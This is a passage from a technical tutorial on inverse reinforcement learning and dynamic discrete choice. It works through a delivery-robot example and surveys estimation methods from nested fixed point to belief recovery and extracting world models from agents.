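Take σ = 1 and suppose there is nothing to do at the depot except unload. Gradient ascent starts from some guess, computes how L would change with each parameter, takes a small step uphill and repeats. Starting from zero rewards, the model predicts 20 bridge trips out of 40, ten fewer than the robot made. The slope of L is 0.8 × 10 = 8 for u(depot) and −10 for u(market), so the depot's value goes up and the market's comes down. The climb stops when the model predicts exactly 30 bridge trips:

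$$\log\frac{30}{10}=1.10=0.8\,u(\text{depot})-u(\text{market})$$

Fixing u(market) = 1 gives u(depot) = 2.62.

The value of 1 for u(market) was an assumption that nothing in the 40 runs supports. Fixing it at 0 or 2 would have given the depot a value of 1.37 or 3.87 with an identical fit, so the runs don't show that the robot values the depot 2.62 times as much as the market. Leaving both values free doesn't solve the problem. Gradient ascent from zero, in small steps, then stops at 0.54 for the depot and −0.67 for the market, only because the path from zero meets the line of solutions there. The temperature is also an assumption, and with σ = 2 and u(market) = 1 the depot's value is 4.00.

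Sampling error adds further uncertainty. The standard error of log(30/10) is √(1/30 + 1/10) = 0.37, so even if p, σ and u(market) are known, a rough 95% interval for u(depot) is 1.73 to 3.52.

### Hidden reasons, or a bonus for randomness

Economists and machine-learning researchers derived the soft Bellman equation from different assumptions about the agent. Economists attribute the variation in the agent's choices to private influences, which add a random amount, called a shock, to an action's reward. If the shocks average zero, V is the average value of the action the agent picks, including its shock.

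In the machine-learning model, which has no shocks, the agent chooses its action probabilities to maximise its average Q plus σ times the entropy of its policy, −Σ π log π, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. The solution is the softmax formula, and the maximum is again V. Kang proves that, with matching scales, a given reward function produces the same Q, policy and distribution of trajectories in both models. No amount of data on states and actions can therefore distinguish the two models.

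The choice between these interpretations still matters once someone acts on the result. In the solution with u(market) = 1, Q is 2.10 for the bridge and 1 for the road. V(junction) is log(e^2.10 + e^1) = 2.39, but the robot's average Q is 0.75 × 2.10 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.82. The other 0.56 is the entropy term. If the robot has hidden reasons, this term is a benefit it gets by going to the market on days when it has a parcel to deliver there. If it likes randomness, the term is the value it places on being unpredictable. If the ten road trips were mistakes, the robot never received the 0.56.

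Suppose the robot's owner forces it to take the bridge every time, which is worth 2.10. The robot loses about 0.29 per run if it had hidden reasons for its choices, but gains about 0.27 if it was making mistakes. The same data and fitted rewards therefore support opposite advice, depending on whether the observer attributes the noise to hidden reasons or to mistakes.

The shock model also assumes that each shock is independent of the others, which fails if the robot carries market parcels all morning. Rawat and Rust call this assumption restrictive and say its purpose is to make computation easier. It can also distort the estimated rewards. If the depot has two equally good unloading bays, the soft Bellman equation adds log 2 = 0.69 to the value of arriving there, so the estimate of u(depot) falls from 2.62 to 1.93. The lower estimate is right if each bay is sometimes better for reasons the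 observer can't see. It is too low if the bays are duplicates, because the robot then gains nothing from the second one.

### Nested fixed point: solve, compare, adjust

In anything larger than the junction, the observer can't write down the answer and has to search for it. Rust's nested fixed point algorithm, which he devised for the bus-engine study, is the most direct way:

1. Guess the reward parameters θ.
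2. Solve the soft Bellman equation for Q under that guess.
3. Compute the softmax policy and the log-likelihood of the recorded actions.
4. Adjust θ to raise the log-likelihood, and go back to step 2 until no adjustment helps.

Step 2 takes the most computation. The usual solver needs only a few rounds, but Rawat and Rust estimate that each round takes around |S|³ operations, where |S| is the number of states. That is a billion operations for 1,000 states and a trillion for 10,000. Oğuz and Bray (2026) point out in *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that the algorithm also has to solve another system of equations for every parameter, at every step, to find which way to adjust θ.

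Solving the Bellman equation in an inner loop for each candidate reward gives the observer the maximum-likelihood estimate. This estimate is statistically efficient, meaning that if the model is right and the data plentiful, no other well-behaved estimator has a smaller error. In 2012, Su and Judd proposed avoiding the inner loop by giving the optimiser the Bellman equation as a constraint, and reported large time savings. According to Rawat and Rust, those savings came from comparing against a slow inner solver. With a fast one, the two methods take about the same time.

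### Hotz and Miller: read the values off the frequencies

The nested algorithm works out what the agent would do in every future state, although the record already contains what the agent did there. Hotz and Miller's two-step estimator, from 1993, exploits this. In the first step the observer tabulates the choice frequencies π̂(a|s). Their log ratios are differences in action value:

$$\sigma\log\frac{\hat\pi(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi(a'\mid s)}=Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')$$

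In the second step the observer substitutes the frequencies into the equation for Q:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\sum_{a'}\hat\pi(a'\mid s')\big[Q(s',a')-\sigma\log\hat\pi(a'\mid s')\big]$$

The term −σ log π̂ is the average hidden shock on the occasions when the agent picks that action. At the junction it is 0.29 for the bridge and 1.39 for the road, because the robot needs a larger shock to choose an action it rarely takes. Once π̂ is filled in, the equation is linear in Q, and the observer can solve it without computing an optimum. If the reward is a weighted sum of K known features, such as distance and road type, the observer solves K + 1 linear systems once, at the start, and then finds the weights by an ordinary regression on the choices.

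The drawback of this method is that the observed frequencies are noisy. If the agent visited a state only three times, its action frequencies there are very rough, and the error carries over into the values of every state that leads there. An action the agent never took has a frequency of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so the observer has to smooth the frequencies first. Aguirregabiria and Mira (2002) dealt with the noise by repeatedly estimating the weights, computing the policy they imply, and using that policy in place of the raw frequencies in the next estimate. Rawat and Rust report that if this procedure converges, it gives the same estimate as nested fixed point applied to the choices, in less time.

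The saving also depends on the reward being a weighted sum. Oğuz and Bray show that if the reward is a neural network, even the two-step estimator has to solve new linear systems whenever the network changes, contrary to what many economists believe. Their method solves all the large systems first, and there are slightly more of these than there are parameters. Each later adjustment then takes seconds instead of hours. Neural networks need to be fitted from many starting points, and with this method 1,000 starts took only 7.7 times as long as one.

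*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) simplifies this approach. Any classifier that predicts actions from states can provide the frequencies. The method then uses log π̂ as a provisional reward, which is −0.29 for the bridge and −1.39 for the road. This reward reproduces the behaviour perfectly, with no future value to add. One linear equation converts it into the reward that satisfies the observer's chosen constraint, such as requiring the rewards in each state to average zero. The provisional reward is enough to compare policies in an unchanged world, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) also points out.

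### Maximum causal entropy: match the totals, assume nothing else

In 2010, Brian Ziebart and colleagues started from averages of the observed behaviour instead of a model of how the agent chooses. In the 40 runs, for example, the robot reached the depot 0.60 times per run and the market 0.25 times. In larger problems, many policies would match such averages. Maximum causal entropy IRL selects the most random of these policies, so that the observer assumes no regularity that the averages don't require. The solution is the softmax policy with soft Bellman values, and the reward weights are the Lagrange multipliers that enforce the match.

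The algorithm alternates between a backward pass, which solves the soft Bellman equation for the current weights, and a forward pass, which follows the resulting policy through the transition model to predict the totals. Each weight then moves in proportion to the observed total minus the predicted one. With zero rewards, the predicted totals are 0.40 depot arrivals and 0.50 market arrivals per run, so the first adjustments are proportional to +0.20 and −0.25. These equal the earlier slopes of 8 and −10 divided by 40 runs, because maximising entropy and maximising likelihood are the same calculation.

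"Causal" refers to a correction to a 2008 version, which maximised the entropy of whole trajectories, which includes the world's randomness as well as the agent's. Rawat and Rust explain that this makes the modelled agent seek out risk. The bridge would get a credit of 0.50 just for being unreliable, and the estimate of u(depot) would drop from 2.62 to 2.00. The two versions agree when every action has a certain outcome, as on a road map.

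### Bayesian IRL: keep every reward that fits

All these methods return a single reward function, which can hide how many others would have done as well. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL (2007) returns a probability distribution over reward functions. The observer states a prior, and the softmax formula gives the likelihood of the observed choices under each reward function. There are too many reward functions to list, so the algorithm explores them by a random walk. At each step, it proposes a small change to the current reward function, solves the MDP again, and compares the prior times the likelihood before and after the change. If this product increases, the algorithm accepts the change. Otherwise, it accepts the change with a probability equal to the new product divided by the old one. After a long run, the reward functions it has visited are a sample from the posterior distribution.

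With u(market) fixed at 1 and a flat prior on u(depot), the posterior for u(depot) has a mean of 2.67 and a standard deviation of 0.47. If u(market) is also unknown, and the two values have independent normal priors of the same width, the 40 runs narrow the distribution across the line 0.8 u(depot) − u(market) = 1.10. Along the line, however, it stays exactly as wide as the prior, and more runs wouldn't narrow it. Methods that return a single answer don't show this remaining uncertainty.

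Ramachandran and Amir put ordinary Bellman values into the softmax formula. This treats the agent's departures from the best action as errors it doesn't foresee. In their model, the depot's second unloading bay adds no value. They also showed that Ng and Russell's margin method is a special case, in which the observer reports only the most probable reward, given a prior that favours rewards of zero.

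| Method | Large calculations needed | Precision with plentiful data | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nested fixed point | Full solution for every trial reward | Best attainable | One reward |
| Hotz–Miller, linear reward | K + 1 linear systems, once | Lower, from noise in the frequencies | One reward |
| Hotz–Miller, repeated | New linear systems each round | Same as nested fixed point on the choices, if it converges | One reward |
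| Maximum causal entropy | Full solution and a forward pass for every step | Equivalent to maximum likelihood | One reward |
| Bayesian IRL | Full solution for every proposed change, often thousands | Depends on the prior wherever the data are silent | A distribution |

A modern computer can easily run nested fixed point on a problem with a few thousand states, so there is little reason to give up its precision at that size. Hotz and Miller's shortcut is worth using when the state space is larger and there is enough observed behaviour to estimate the choice frequencies reliably.

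### Two hundred million states: Google Maps

In the largest published application, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Barnes, Abueg and colleagues inferred travellers' preferences from the routes they took. Their MDP has about 200 million states, each a stretch of road. The actions are turns, the outcomes are certain, and every stretch has a reward of zero or less until the traveller arrives. They trained on 110 million routes and tested on 10 million, all from trips people made with the app's navigation running.

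Learning a reward rather than a policy was practical here, because a policy for driving to the airport is useless for driving to the station. A single table with a reward for each stretch of road works for every destination, and an ordinary shortest-path search can use it to find the best route.

To make training practical, Barnes and colleagues split the world into regions and used softmax choices only for the first few steps of a route, assuming the single best path after that. Using ten softmax steps gave better routes than the full maximum-entropy method and trained 70% faster. The full method also tended to fail when rewards were too close to zero, because the number of long detours then grows faster than their probabilities shrink, and the soft Bellman equation has no finite solution. Training the final global model took 1.4 GPU-years, spread across a cluster.

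The main result is a relative improvement of 16 to 24% in route quality over Google's existing method, which chose the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for such things as U-turns and unpaved roads. Route quality is the share of test trips for which the model's best route exactly matched the traveller's. For driving worldwide, this share rose from 42.8% to 49.6%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, it rose from 44.8% to 55.6% in nine test cities; there were no worldwide data. Partial overlap between the routes improved much less, from 0.69 to 0.72 for driving worldwide. Nobody measured whether travellers arrived sooner or were happier. Some travellers were presumably following the app's own suggestion, in which case a match is weak evidence of what they wanted.

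Most of the gain over simpler models came from making the reward more flexible. In the nine cities, a reward built from a few thousand weights on road features matched 45.5% of driving routes. Giving every stretch of road its own adjustable reward, about 360 million parameters worldwide, raised that to 49.3%, and adding a neural network raised it to 50.3%. The standard maximum-entropy algorithm reached 50.1% with the same flexible reward.

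Many of those 360 million numbers may not represent preferences. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model learned a large positive adjustment for that stretch. The adjustment compensates for the map's error and doesn't show that drivers prefer the road. This is harmless when recommending routes, but it misleads anyone who wants to know what drivers value.

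### Doing without the transition model

Road maps are a special case because the observer knows where each turn leads. When outcomes are uncertain and there are too many states to tabulate, estimating the transition model becomes the main difficulty. Model-free estimators don't estimate this model and instead work directly from the recorded steps (s, a, s').

*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) presents GLADIUS, which trains two neural networks. One estimates Q(s,a), and the other estimates the average value of the next state. Subtracting γ times the second from the first leaves the reward. Training fits the networks to the agent's actions and penalises them for violating the soft Bellman equation. The second network is necessary because a single recorded outcome depends partly on chance. When the robot lands in the ditch,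 a method that compared Q with that single outcome would treat a correct Q for the bridge as much too high.

Kang and colleagues tested GLADIUS on a simulated version of the bus-engine problem, in which maintenance costs 1 per unit of mileage and replacement costs 5. They compared it with nested fixed point, which they gave the exact transition probabilities and the correct formula for the costs. The figures are average percentage errors in the recovered rewards:

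| Simulated buses | GLADIUS | Nested fixed point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 3.44 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| 5,000 | 0.12 | 0.40 |

Kang and colleagues explain that GLADIUS had the lower average error despite having less information because the average counts each state as often as it occurs in the data. Most buses had mileages of 5 or less, where the neural networks fit very closely. At a mileage of 10, which was absent from the 1,000-bus data they examined, the true reward was −10, and nested fixed point gave −10.12 while GLADIUS gave −9.36. Unlike the network, the correct formula used by nested fixed point extrapolates, which matters to an observer who wants to predict behaviour in unfamiliar states.

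The stronger evidence for GLADIUS comes from large state spaces. Kang and colleagues added up to 100 irrelevant variables to the state without labelling them as irrelevant. With all 100, there are about 10¹³⁰ possible states, too many for any method that tabulates them. With 1,000 buses, GLADIUS's error rose from 1.24% with two irrelevant variables to 11.35% with 100. A network trained only to imitate the choices had errors of 151% and 289% in the same two tests.

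GLADIUS still needs the reward of one action in every state as an input, just as the junction calculation needed u(market) = 1. It never estimates transition probabilities, but it assumes rational expectations, so it would infer the wrong rewards for a robot that distrusted the bridge without good reason.

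## Recovering what the agent believes about its world

A robot that distrusts the bridge without good reason can still choose sensibly given its beliefs. Suppose reaching the depot is worth 3 to it and reaching the market is worth 1, and it thinks the bridge works 30% of the time when it actually works 80% of the time. It values the bridge at 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, slightly less than the road's value of 1. With σ = 1, it takes the bridge on about 48% of its runs. If it knew the true probability, it would value the bridge at 2.4 and take it on about 80% of its runs.

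An observer who assumes that the robot knows the true figure sees it give up a value of 2.4 for a value of 1 on more than half its runs. The observer might conclude that the robot chooses almost at random, or might keep σ = 1 and u(market) = 1, fit the rewards to the choices, and wrongly conclude that the depot is worth only 1.13. That error shows up if the robot sees the bridge's record, because the robot then takes the bridge on 80% of its runs while the observer's model still predicts 48%.

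People make mistakes about ordinary physics that resemble the robot's. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) cites a classic finding that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia when they judge how projectiles move. Similarly, a driver who skids on an icy road may have thought it was dry and steered well for a dry road.

### Estimating rewards and beliefs together

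Herman and colleagues estimate their three unknowns together, using a method called simultaneous estimation of rewards and dynamics (SERD). Its parameters are θ_R for the reward function, θ_A for the believed transition model p_A, and θ_T for the true transition model p.

The log-likelihood has one term for each choice and one for each outcome:

$$L(\theta)=\sum_t\big[\log\pi_{\theta_R,\theta_A}(a_t\mid s_t)+\log p_{\theta_T}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\big]$$

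SERD climbs this function by gradient ascent. To do so, it has to know how a small change in a believed probability alters the agent's choices, and the effect passes through Q. With σ = 1, the softmax formula gives:

$$\frac{\partial\log\pi(a\mid s)}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial\theta}-\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)\,\frac{\partial Q(s,a')}{\partial\theta}$$

An action becomes more likely if the change raises its value by more than it raises the agent's average. For a parameter of the believed model, differentiating the soft Bellman equation gives the change in value:

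$$\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial\theta}=\gamma\sum_{s'}\frac{\partial p_A(s'\mid s,a)}{\partial\theta}V(s')+\gamma\sum_{s'}p_A(s'\mid s,a)\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\frac{\partial Q(s',a')}{\partial\theta}$$

The first sum is the immediate effect of expecting better or worse next states. The second is the effect of the same change on later decisions. No decisions follow the one at the junction, so the second sum is zero there. If the depot is worth 3, raising p_A by 0.01 raises the value of the bridge by 0.03 and does not change the value of the road.

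The algorithm runs in a loop like that of nested fixed point, except that it adjusts the transition probabilities as well as the rewards:

1. Start with transition probabilities from smoothed counts and with random reward weights.
2. Compute Q and the softmax policy under the current rewards and beliefs.
3. Solve the equation for the change in Q, for every parameter.
4. Add up the gradients over the whole record, take a step uphill, and return to step 2 until the estimates settle.

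Repeated substitution solves step 3, as it does the soft Bellman equation. Herman and colleagues point out that the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of state-action pairs for a direct solution, but only with the square for each round of substitution.

SERD can estimate transitions that nobody recorded, because an agent's choices are evidence of what it believes about them. For example, if the robot avoids the tunnel and its beliefs are accurate, that is evidence that the tunnel seldom leads anywhere good. Herman and colleagues assume accurate beliefs in their experiments, where they use one set of parameters for both the believed and the true model.

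The simulated agent crossed a grid made from a satellite image. It could stay put or move in four directions. On open ground, a move succeeded with probability 0.8 and slipped to each side with probability 0.1. In forest, the probability of success was only 0.3, so the agent had to weigh short cuts through the trees against longer, safer routes. The reward was higher on roads and highest at the goal. SERD had to learn two reward weights and 45 transition parameters: five possible outcomes for each of the four moves on each terrain, and five for staying put.

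Herman and colleagues compared SERD with maximum causal entropy IRL, which used the counted transitions unchanged, and with an older method, relative entropy IRL. SERD gave new demonstrations a higher probability than either, and the difference was statistically significant with more than 3 demonstrations. SERD also did best when they moved the learned rewards and transitions to a second satellite image, where its advantage was significant with more than 12 demonstrations.

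This is good evidence that, when demonstrations are few, an expert's choices help an observer learn how the world works. It doesn't show that SERD can detect a false belief, because the simulated expert had no false beliefs and the fitted model didn't allow for any.

### Optimism that passes for reward

An agent may take an action because it values the likely result highly or because it is too optimistic about the result. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) shows that each step of fitting the choices alone raises the rewards along the agent's observed path and also changes the agent's believed model so that the observed actions seem to lead to more valuable states. Each step does the reverse for the actions the fitted policy would have taken instead. An observer generally cannot use choices alone to distinguish the two explanations,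 however many choices they record.

Wei and colleagues restrain the beliefs with a prior that the agent's model is accurate. Their method maximises the average, over all recorded steps, of:

$$\log\pi(a\mid s)+\lambda\log p_A(s'\mid s,a)$$

The second term favours beliefs that would have predicted what happened. The number λ sets how strongly the observer assumes that the agent's beliefs are correct. At λ = 0 the term vanishes, so the beliefs don't have to fit what happened, while a very large λ amounts to assuming rational expectations wherever there are data.

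The original 40 runs illustrate the prior's effect. If the observer knows that the depot is worth 3 and the market 1, the 30 bridge trips and 10 road trips fit best with p_A = (1.10 + 1)/3 = 0.70. Setting λ = 1 moves the estimate to 0.77, and larger values of λ move it towards 0.80, the share of crossings that succeeded.

If the observer doesn't know what the depot is worth, any λ above 0 gives p_A = 0.80 and u(depot) = 2.62. For every p_A, some value of u(depot) fits the choices perfectly, so the prior alone determines the estimate of p_A. If the robot was mistaken about the bridge, both estimates are wrong.

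Wei and colleagues tested the prior on a grid of 25 squares, where an expert walked from the lower left corner to the upper right, the only rewarding square. They compared their method with a two-stage method that first fits the transitions, then holds them fixed while it fits the rewards. Each method estimated how the reward was spread over the grid from 100 trajectories of 50 steps.

| Method | Weight on the true goal (correct value 1.00) |
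| --- | --- |
| Two-stage | 0.36 |
| Joint, λ = 0.001 | 0.21 |
| Joint, λ = 0.5 | 0.43 |
| Joint, λ = 10 | 0.41 |

With λ = 0.001, the joint method did worse than the two-stage method, which fits the transitions first. It gave a weight of 0.11 to a square three rows down and three columns across from the goal. With the two larger values of λ, nearly all the weight fell on squares close to the goal. Wei and colleagues also simulated walks under each set of estimated beliefs. With the weakest prior, the walker often moved diagonally, which the grid doesn't allow, and these impossible moves tended to point towards the goal. The two-stage method also produced impossible moves, but in no particular direction. As the analysis predicts, the beliefs estimated with the weak prior were more optimistic than the expert's actual beliefs.

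Wei and colleagues liken λ = 0.001 to SERD. This comparison fits the general form of SERD, which doesn't require the believed model to match the outcomes. But Herman and colleagues tested a version in which the same parameters had to explain both choices and outcomes, which is equivalent to λ = 1.

The prior acts only on state-action pairs in the data, so the agent's choices still shape the inferred beliefs about untried actions. With a large λ, those beliefs become pessimistic, as if the agent had avoided these actions because it expected the worst. This pessimism is useful for imitation. Wei and colleagues derived two algorithms from this approach, which beat earlier methods on six of nine combinations of simulated robot and dataset. Those scores measure how well the learned policy performs, and it can perform well even if the recovered beliefs differ from the expert's. It was also safe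 to assume accurate beliefs in the grid, where the expert presumably knew how squares connect. Wei and colleagues leave open which prior would suit people with biased beliefs.

### Agents that cannot see the whole state

An animal looking for food rarely knows the full state of its surroundings. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) represents this by adding observations to an MDP. After each action the agent receives an observation o, with probability O(o|s',a) if the new state is s'. It never sees s' itself. Instead it keeps a belief state b, which gives a probability to every state, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

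$$b'(s')\;\propto\;O(o\mid s',a)\sum_s p(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

The belief state b contains everything in the agent's history that bears on its decision. If the modeller treats b as the state, the POMDP becomes an ordinary MDP with a policy π(a|b), and the earlier methods apply. However, the agent may now be unsure or mistaken about the present state, and it may also use the wrong probabilities when it updates its beliefs.

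Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, try to recover an agent's rewards, the probabilities it uses and its moment-to-moment beliefs. They assume that the agent knows the structure of its task and acts nearly optimally, but may be wrong about some of the parameter values. These assumptions leave only a handful of parameters to estimate.

Their test is a foraging task with two boxes, in which food appears and disappears at random. Each box displays one of five colours. Redder colours make food more likely, but none is conclusive. The forager can walk between the boxes, rest at a spot in the middle, or press a button to open the box in front of it. Food is worth 1, pressing the button costs 0.3, each of the two steps between boxes costs 0.2, and resting in the middle brings 0.2. Wu and colleagues simulated a forager with mistaken beliefs:

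| Quantity | True values | Forager's assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance per step that food appears (box 1, box 2) | 0.15, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.15 |
| Chance per step that food disappears (box 1, box 2) | 0.05, 0.04 | 0.10, 0.08 |
| Colour settings (a wider gap makes colours more informative) | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.42, 0.66 |

Suppose the forager has just emptied box 1 and walks away. Three steps later, before it looks at any colour, it puts the chance of new food at 0.44. The true chance is 0.37, so it overestimates its chance of finding food if it returns early.

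The observer sees the actions, the colours and any food obtained, but never the belief state. Wu and colleagues therefore use expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The first calculates how probable each sequence of belief states is, given the current estimates of the parameters. The second adjusts the parameters to make the actions and the belief updates more probable. Estimates from 5,000 time steps of behaviour were close to the forager's actual assumptions and costs. A second simulated forager, built from these estimates, took each action about as often as the first and waited about as long between button presses.

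The remaining errors follow the pattern that Wei and colleagues describe. The estimated forager seems to have been somewhat too optimistic about food, and a higher estimated cost of pressing the button offset this. Even with the task's structure fixed, beliefs and rewards could partly substitute for each other.

In an experiment with a real animal, the observer doesn't know exactly what the animal perceived, because the noise in its senses is private. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) therefore averages over many sequences of perceptions that the animal might have had. The method also handles continuous movement, for which solving the decision problem again for every guess about the animal's beliefs and rewards would take too long. It first trains a single pair of neural networks on a whole family of agents.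 The networks take an agent's assumed beliefs and rewards as inputs, and one of them returns the best action for that agent. The observer can then adjust those inputs until the predicted actions match the recorded ones.

Kwon and colleagues tried this on "catching fireflies", a task that neuroscientists already use. A target flashes on a virtual plain, and the subject has to steer to where it appeared and stop. There are no landmarks, so the subject must judge its position from how the ground seems to flow past. With 500 trials from a simulated subject, the estimated parameters closely matched the true ones.

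Both studies used simulated agents, whose true beliefs and rewards were known. They show that the method works on an agent that is rational within the assumed structure. An animal might instead follow a rule of thumb, and the method would still return beliefs and rewards for it.

### Learning beliefs from tasks with known goals

An observer who knows an agent's goals on some tasks can learn its beliefs from those tasks, then use the beliefs to infer its goals on others. The observer at the junction could estimate p_A only because it already knew what the robot wanted. With the depot worth 3, the sampling error of 0.37 in the log odds becomes 0.12 in p_A. A 95% interval around 0.70 therefore runs from 0.46 to 0.94, so forty runs are too few to show that the robot is wrong about the bridge.

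Reddy and colleagues developed an algorithm for this called inverse soft Q-learning. Each known task i has its own reward r_i and its own action values Q_i, but all tasks share one believed model. The algorithm adjusts the action values and the believed model together to minimise:

$$-\sum_i\sum_{(s,a)}\log\pi_i(a\mid s)\;+\;\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i\sum_{s,a}\Big(Q_i(s,a)-\sum_{s'}p_A(s'\mid s,a)\big[r_i(s,a,s')+\gamma V_i(s')\big]\Big)^2$$

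The first part measures how badly the action values explain the recorded choices. The second penalises action values that the known rewards and the believed model could not have produced, and ρ sets the size of the penalty. Like GLADIUS, the algorithm never has to solve a complete decision problem inside a loop.

Observing one task isn't enough to identify a person's beliefs. If the person only ever heads for one target, the observer could explain every keypress by a belief that all keys lead straight there. Demonstrations on several targets rule this out, because the same beliefs have to explain the keypresses towards every target. Reddy and colleagues also tried a second constraint, assuming that any effect the person expects from a key is one that some key really has. A person might mix up "left" and "down", for instance, but wouldn't expect a key to make them jump across the screen.

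The first test of the algorithm used simulated people navigating a grid of 49 squares, with 1,000 demonstrations for each target. These people mixed up what the keys did, either in the same way everywhere or differently from place to place. The learned beliefs became more accurate as the number of targets grew. Beliefs were much easier to recover when the mix-up was the same everywhere, and the second restraint helped reliably only in that case.

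In another simulation, the arrow keys changed a dot's acceleration, but the user believed the keys set its velocity and that there was no inertia. As a result, the user kept overshooting the target. The algorithm recovered this mistaken belief exactly, inferring a model in which inertia was 0 and the user had full control over velocity.

Reddy and colleagues then tested whether knowing users' beliefs helps to recover unknown rewards. On the grid, maximum causal entropy IRL failed under the assumption that users knew what the keys did, but learned accurate rewards with the recovered beliefs. A variant of SERD that estimated beliefs and rewards together did better than random guessing but much worse than the two-step approach. The two-step approach presumably did better partly because it had extra information from tasks whose goals were known, which is also the reason for learning beliefs separately.

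The test with real people used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The game had nine possible landing sites. The 12 participants, whose average age was 24, practised briefly, then each played 45 rounds with computer assistance and 45 without, in an order that varied between people. To represent the players' beliefs, Reddy and colleagues drew 100 random versions of the game's physics, each with its own engine power, speed and other settings, and used the players' actions to estimate how much weight to give each version.

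The beliefs that best explained the unassisted play were that the game ran more slowly than it really did. This fits the way people crashed, which looked as if they had underestimated gravity. The assistance program used these beliefs to work out where a player expected each keypress to take the spacecraft, and fired whichever thrusters would come closest to that result in the real game. It had no information about which site the player was aiming for.

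Assisted players landed successfully far more often (F(1,11) = 109.58, p < 0.0001) and crashed far less often (F(1,11) = 126.33, p < 0.0001). The spacecraft's average speed fell by 30%, and players went from 18 to 84 actions a minute. On a seven-point scale, agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

The assistance clearly helped players, but the evidence that it did so by inferring their beliefs is weaker. The study compared it only with no assistance, and a program that just slowed the spacecraft down might have helped players regardless of what they believed. A model in which players believe the game runs slower than it does would also fit players who understood the physics but couldn't react in time. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real rules but plan with simpler ones because that takes less effort. The algorithm can also recover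 only simple beliefs, with at most seven parameters in the continuous tasks.

### Setting goals to extract the whole model

With enough known goals, an observer can recover an agent's transition probabilities one by one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that this works for any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of tasks. Their procedure derives the model from a policy and many goals, whereas planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model.

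The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent sees the state in full.
- The transition probabilities stay the same over time, and it is possible to get from any state to any other.
- The agent accepts a goal as an input and responds deterministically to a given goal and history.
- For every goal made of up to n sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

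A goal can be a sequence, such as "reach the junction, take the bridge, then be at the depot", and can include alternatives joined by "or". The depth of a sequence is the number of sub-goals in it. The method requires no assumptions about how the agent works internally or how it was trained.

Suppose the delivery robot can always get back to the junction, even from the ditch. The observer lets it succeed either by taking the bridge first and then having at most k successes in ten further crossings, or by taking the road first and then having more than k. Its first move shows which outcome it thinks is more likely. If p = 0.80, the chance of at most 7 successes is 0.32, so for k = 7 a perfect robot starts with the road. The chance of at most 8 is 0.62, so for k = 8 it starts with the bridge. The procedure takes the midpoint between 7 and 8 and estimates p at 0.75. With 100 crossings instead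 of ten, the robot switches to the bridge at k = 80 and the estimate is 0.795.

A mediocre robot reveals nearly as much. If it achieves only half the best possible chance of success (δ = 0.5), it may switch at 8 or at 9, so the estimate is 0.75 or 0.85. In general, Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most:

$$\big|\hat p(s'\mid s,a)-p(s'\mid s,a)\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,\big(1-p(s'\mid s,a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

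Each crossing takes two sub-goals and the first move takes one, so a goal of 100 crossings has a depth of 201. For p = 0.80, this depth limits the error to 0.04 for a perfect robot and 0.06 for one with δ = 0.5. Longer goals make up for a high failure rate. Rare outcomes are harder to estimate, because at the same depth the error limit for an outcome with a 1% chance is also about 1%. An agent could meet the theorem's conditions without knowing that such an outcome is possible.

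Because the theorem requires the agent to succeed in the real world, the extracted model has to resemble the true one. Richens and colleagues also describe a version for agents with false beliefs. If the agent is competent according to its own model, the same procedure returns that model, including its mistakes. If a robot thought the bridge worked 30% of the time, it would switch at k = 3, and an observer who knew nothing about the bridge would get an estimate of 0.25 from ten crossings.

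Their experiment used randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned their own transition models from random exploration and planned with them, while the extraction procedure saw only their choices. The figures are average errors in the extracted probabilities:

| Steps of exploration | Goals of depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
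| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some of the goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them, but the procedure still worked. Beyond a depth of 50, longer goals hardly reduced the error but more exploration did, so most of the remaining error probably came from the agents' own models. With 10,000 steps spread over 100 state-action pairs, an agent sees each pair about 100 times, and estimating a probability of 0.2 by counting outcomes would give an average error of about 0.03. The agents already had explicit models, so the experiment tests the extraction procedure but not the larger claim that competent agents must have such models.

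The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model, but not that the agent plans with one. The procedure also requires an agent that will accept long, artificial goals, such as trying to cross a bridge a hundred times and succeeding at most eighty times. Some software may accept such goals, but an observer can't give them to a wild animal. The proof doesn't cover agents that see only part of the state, such as the forager with its two boxes.

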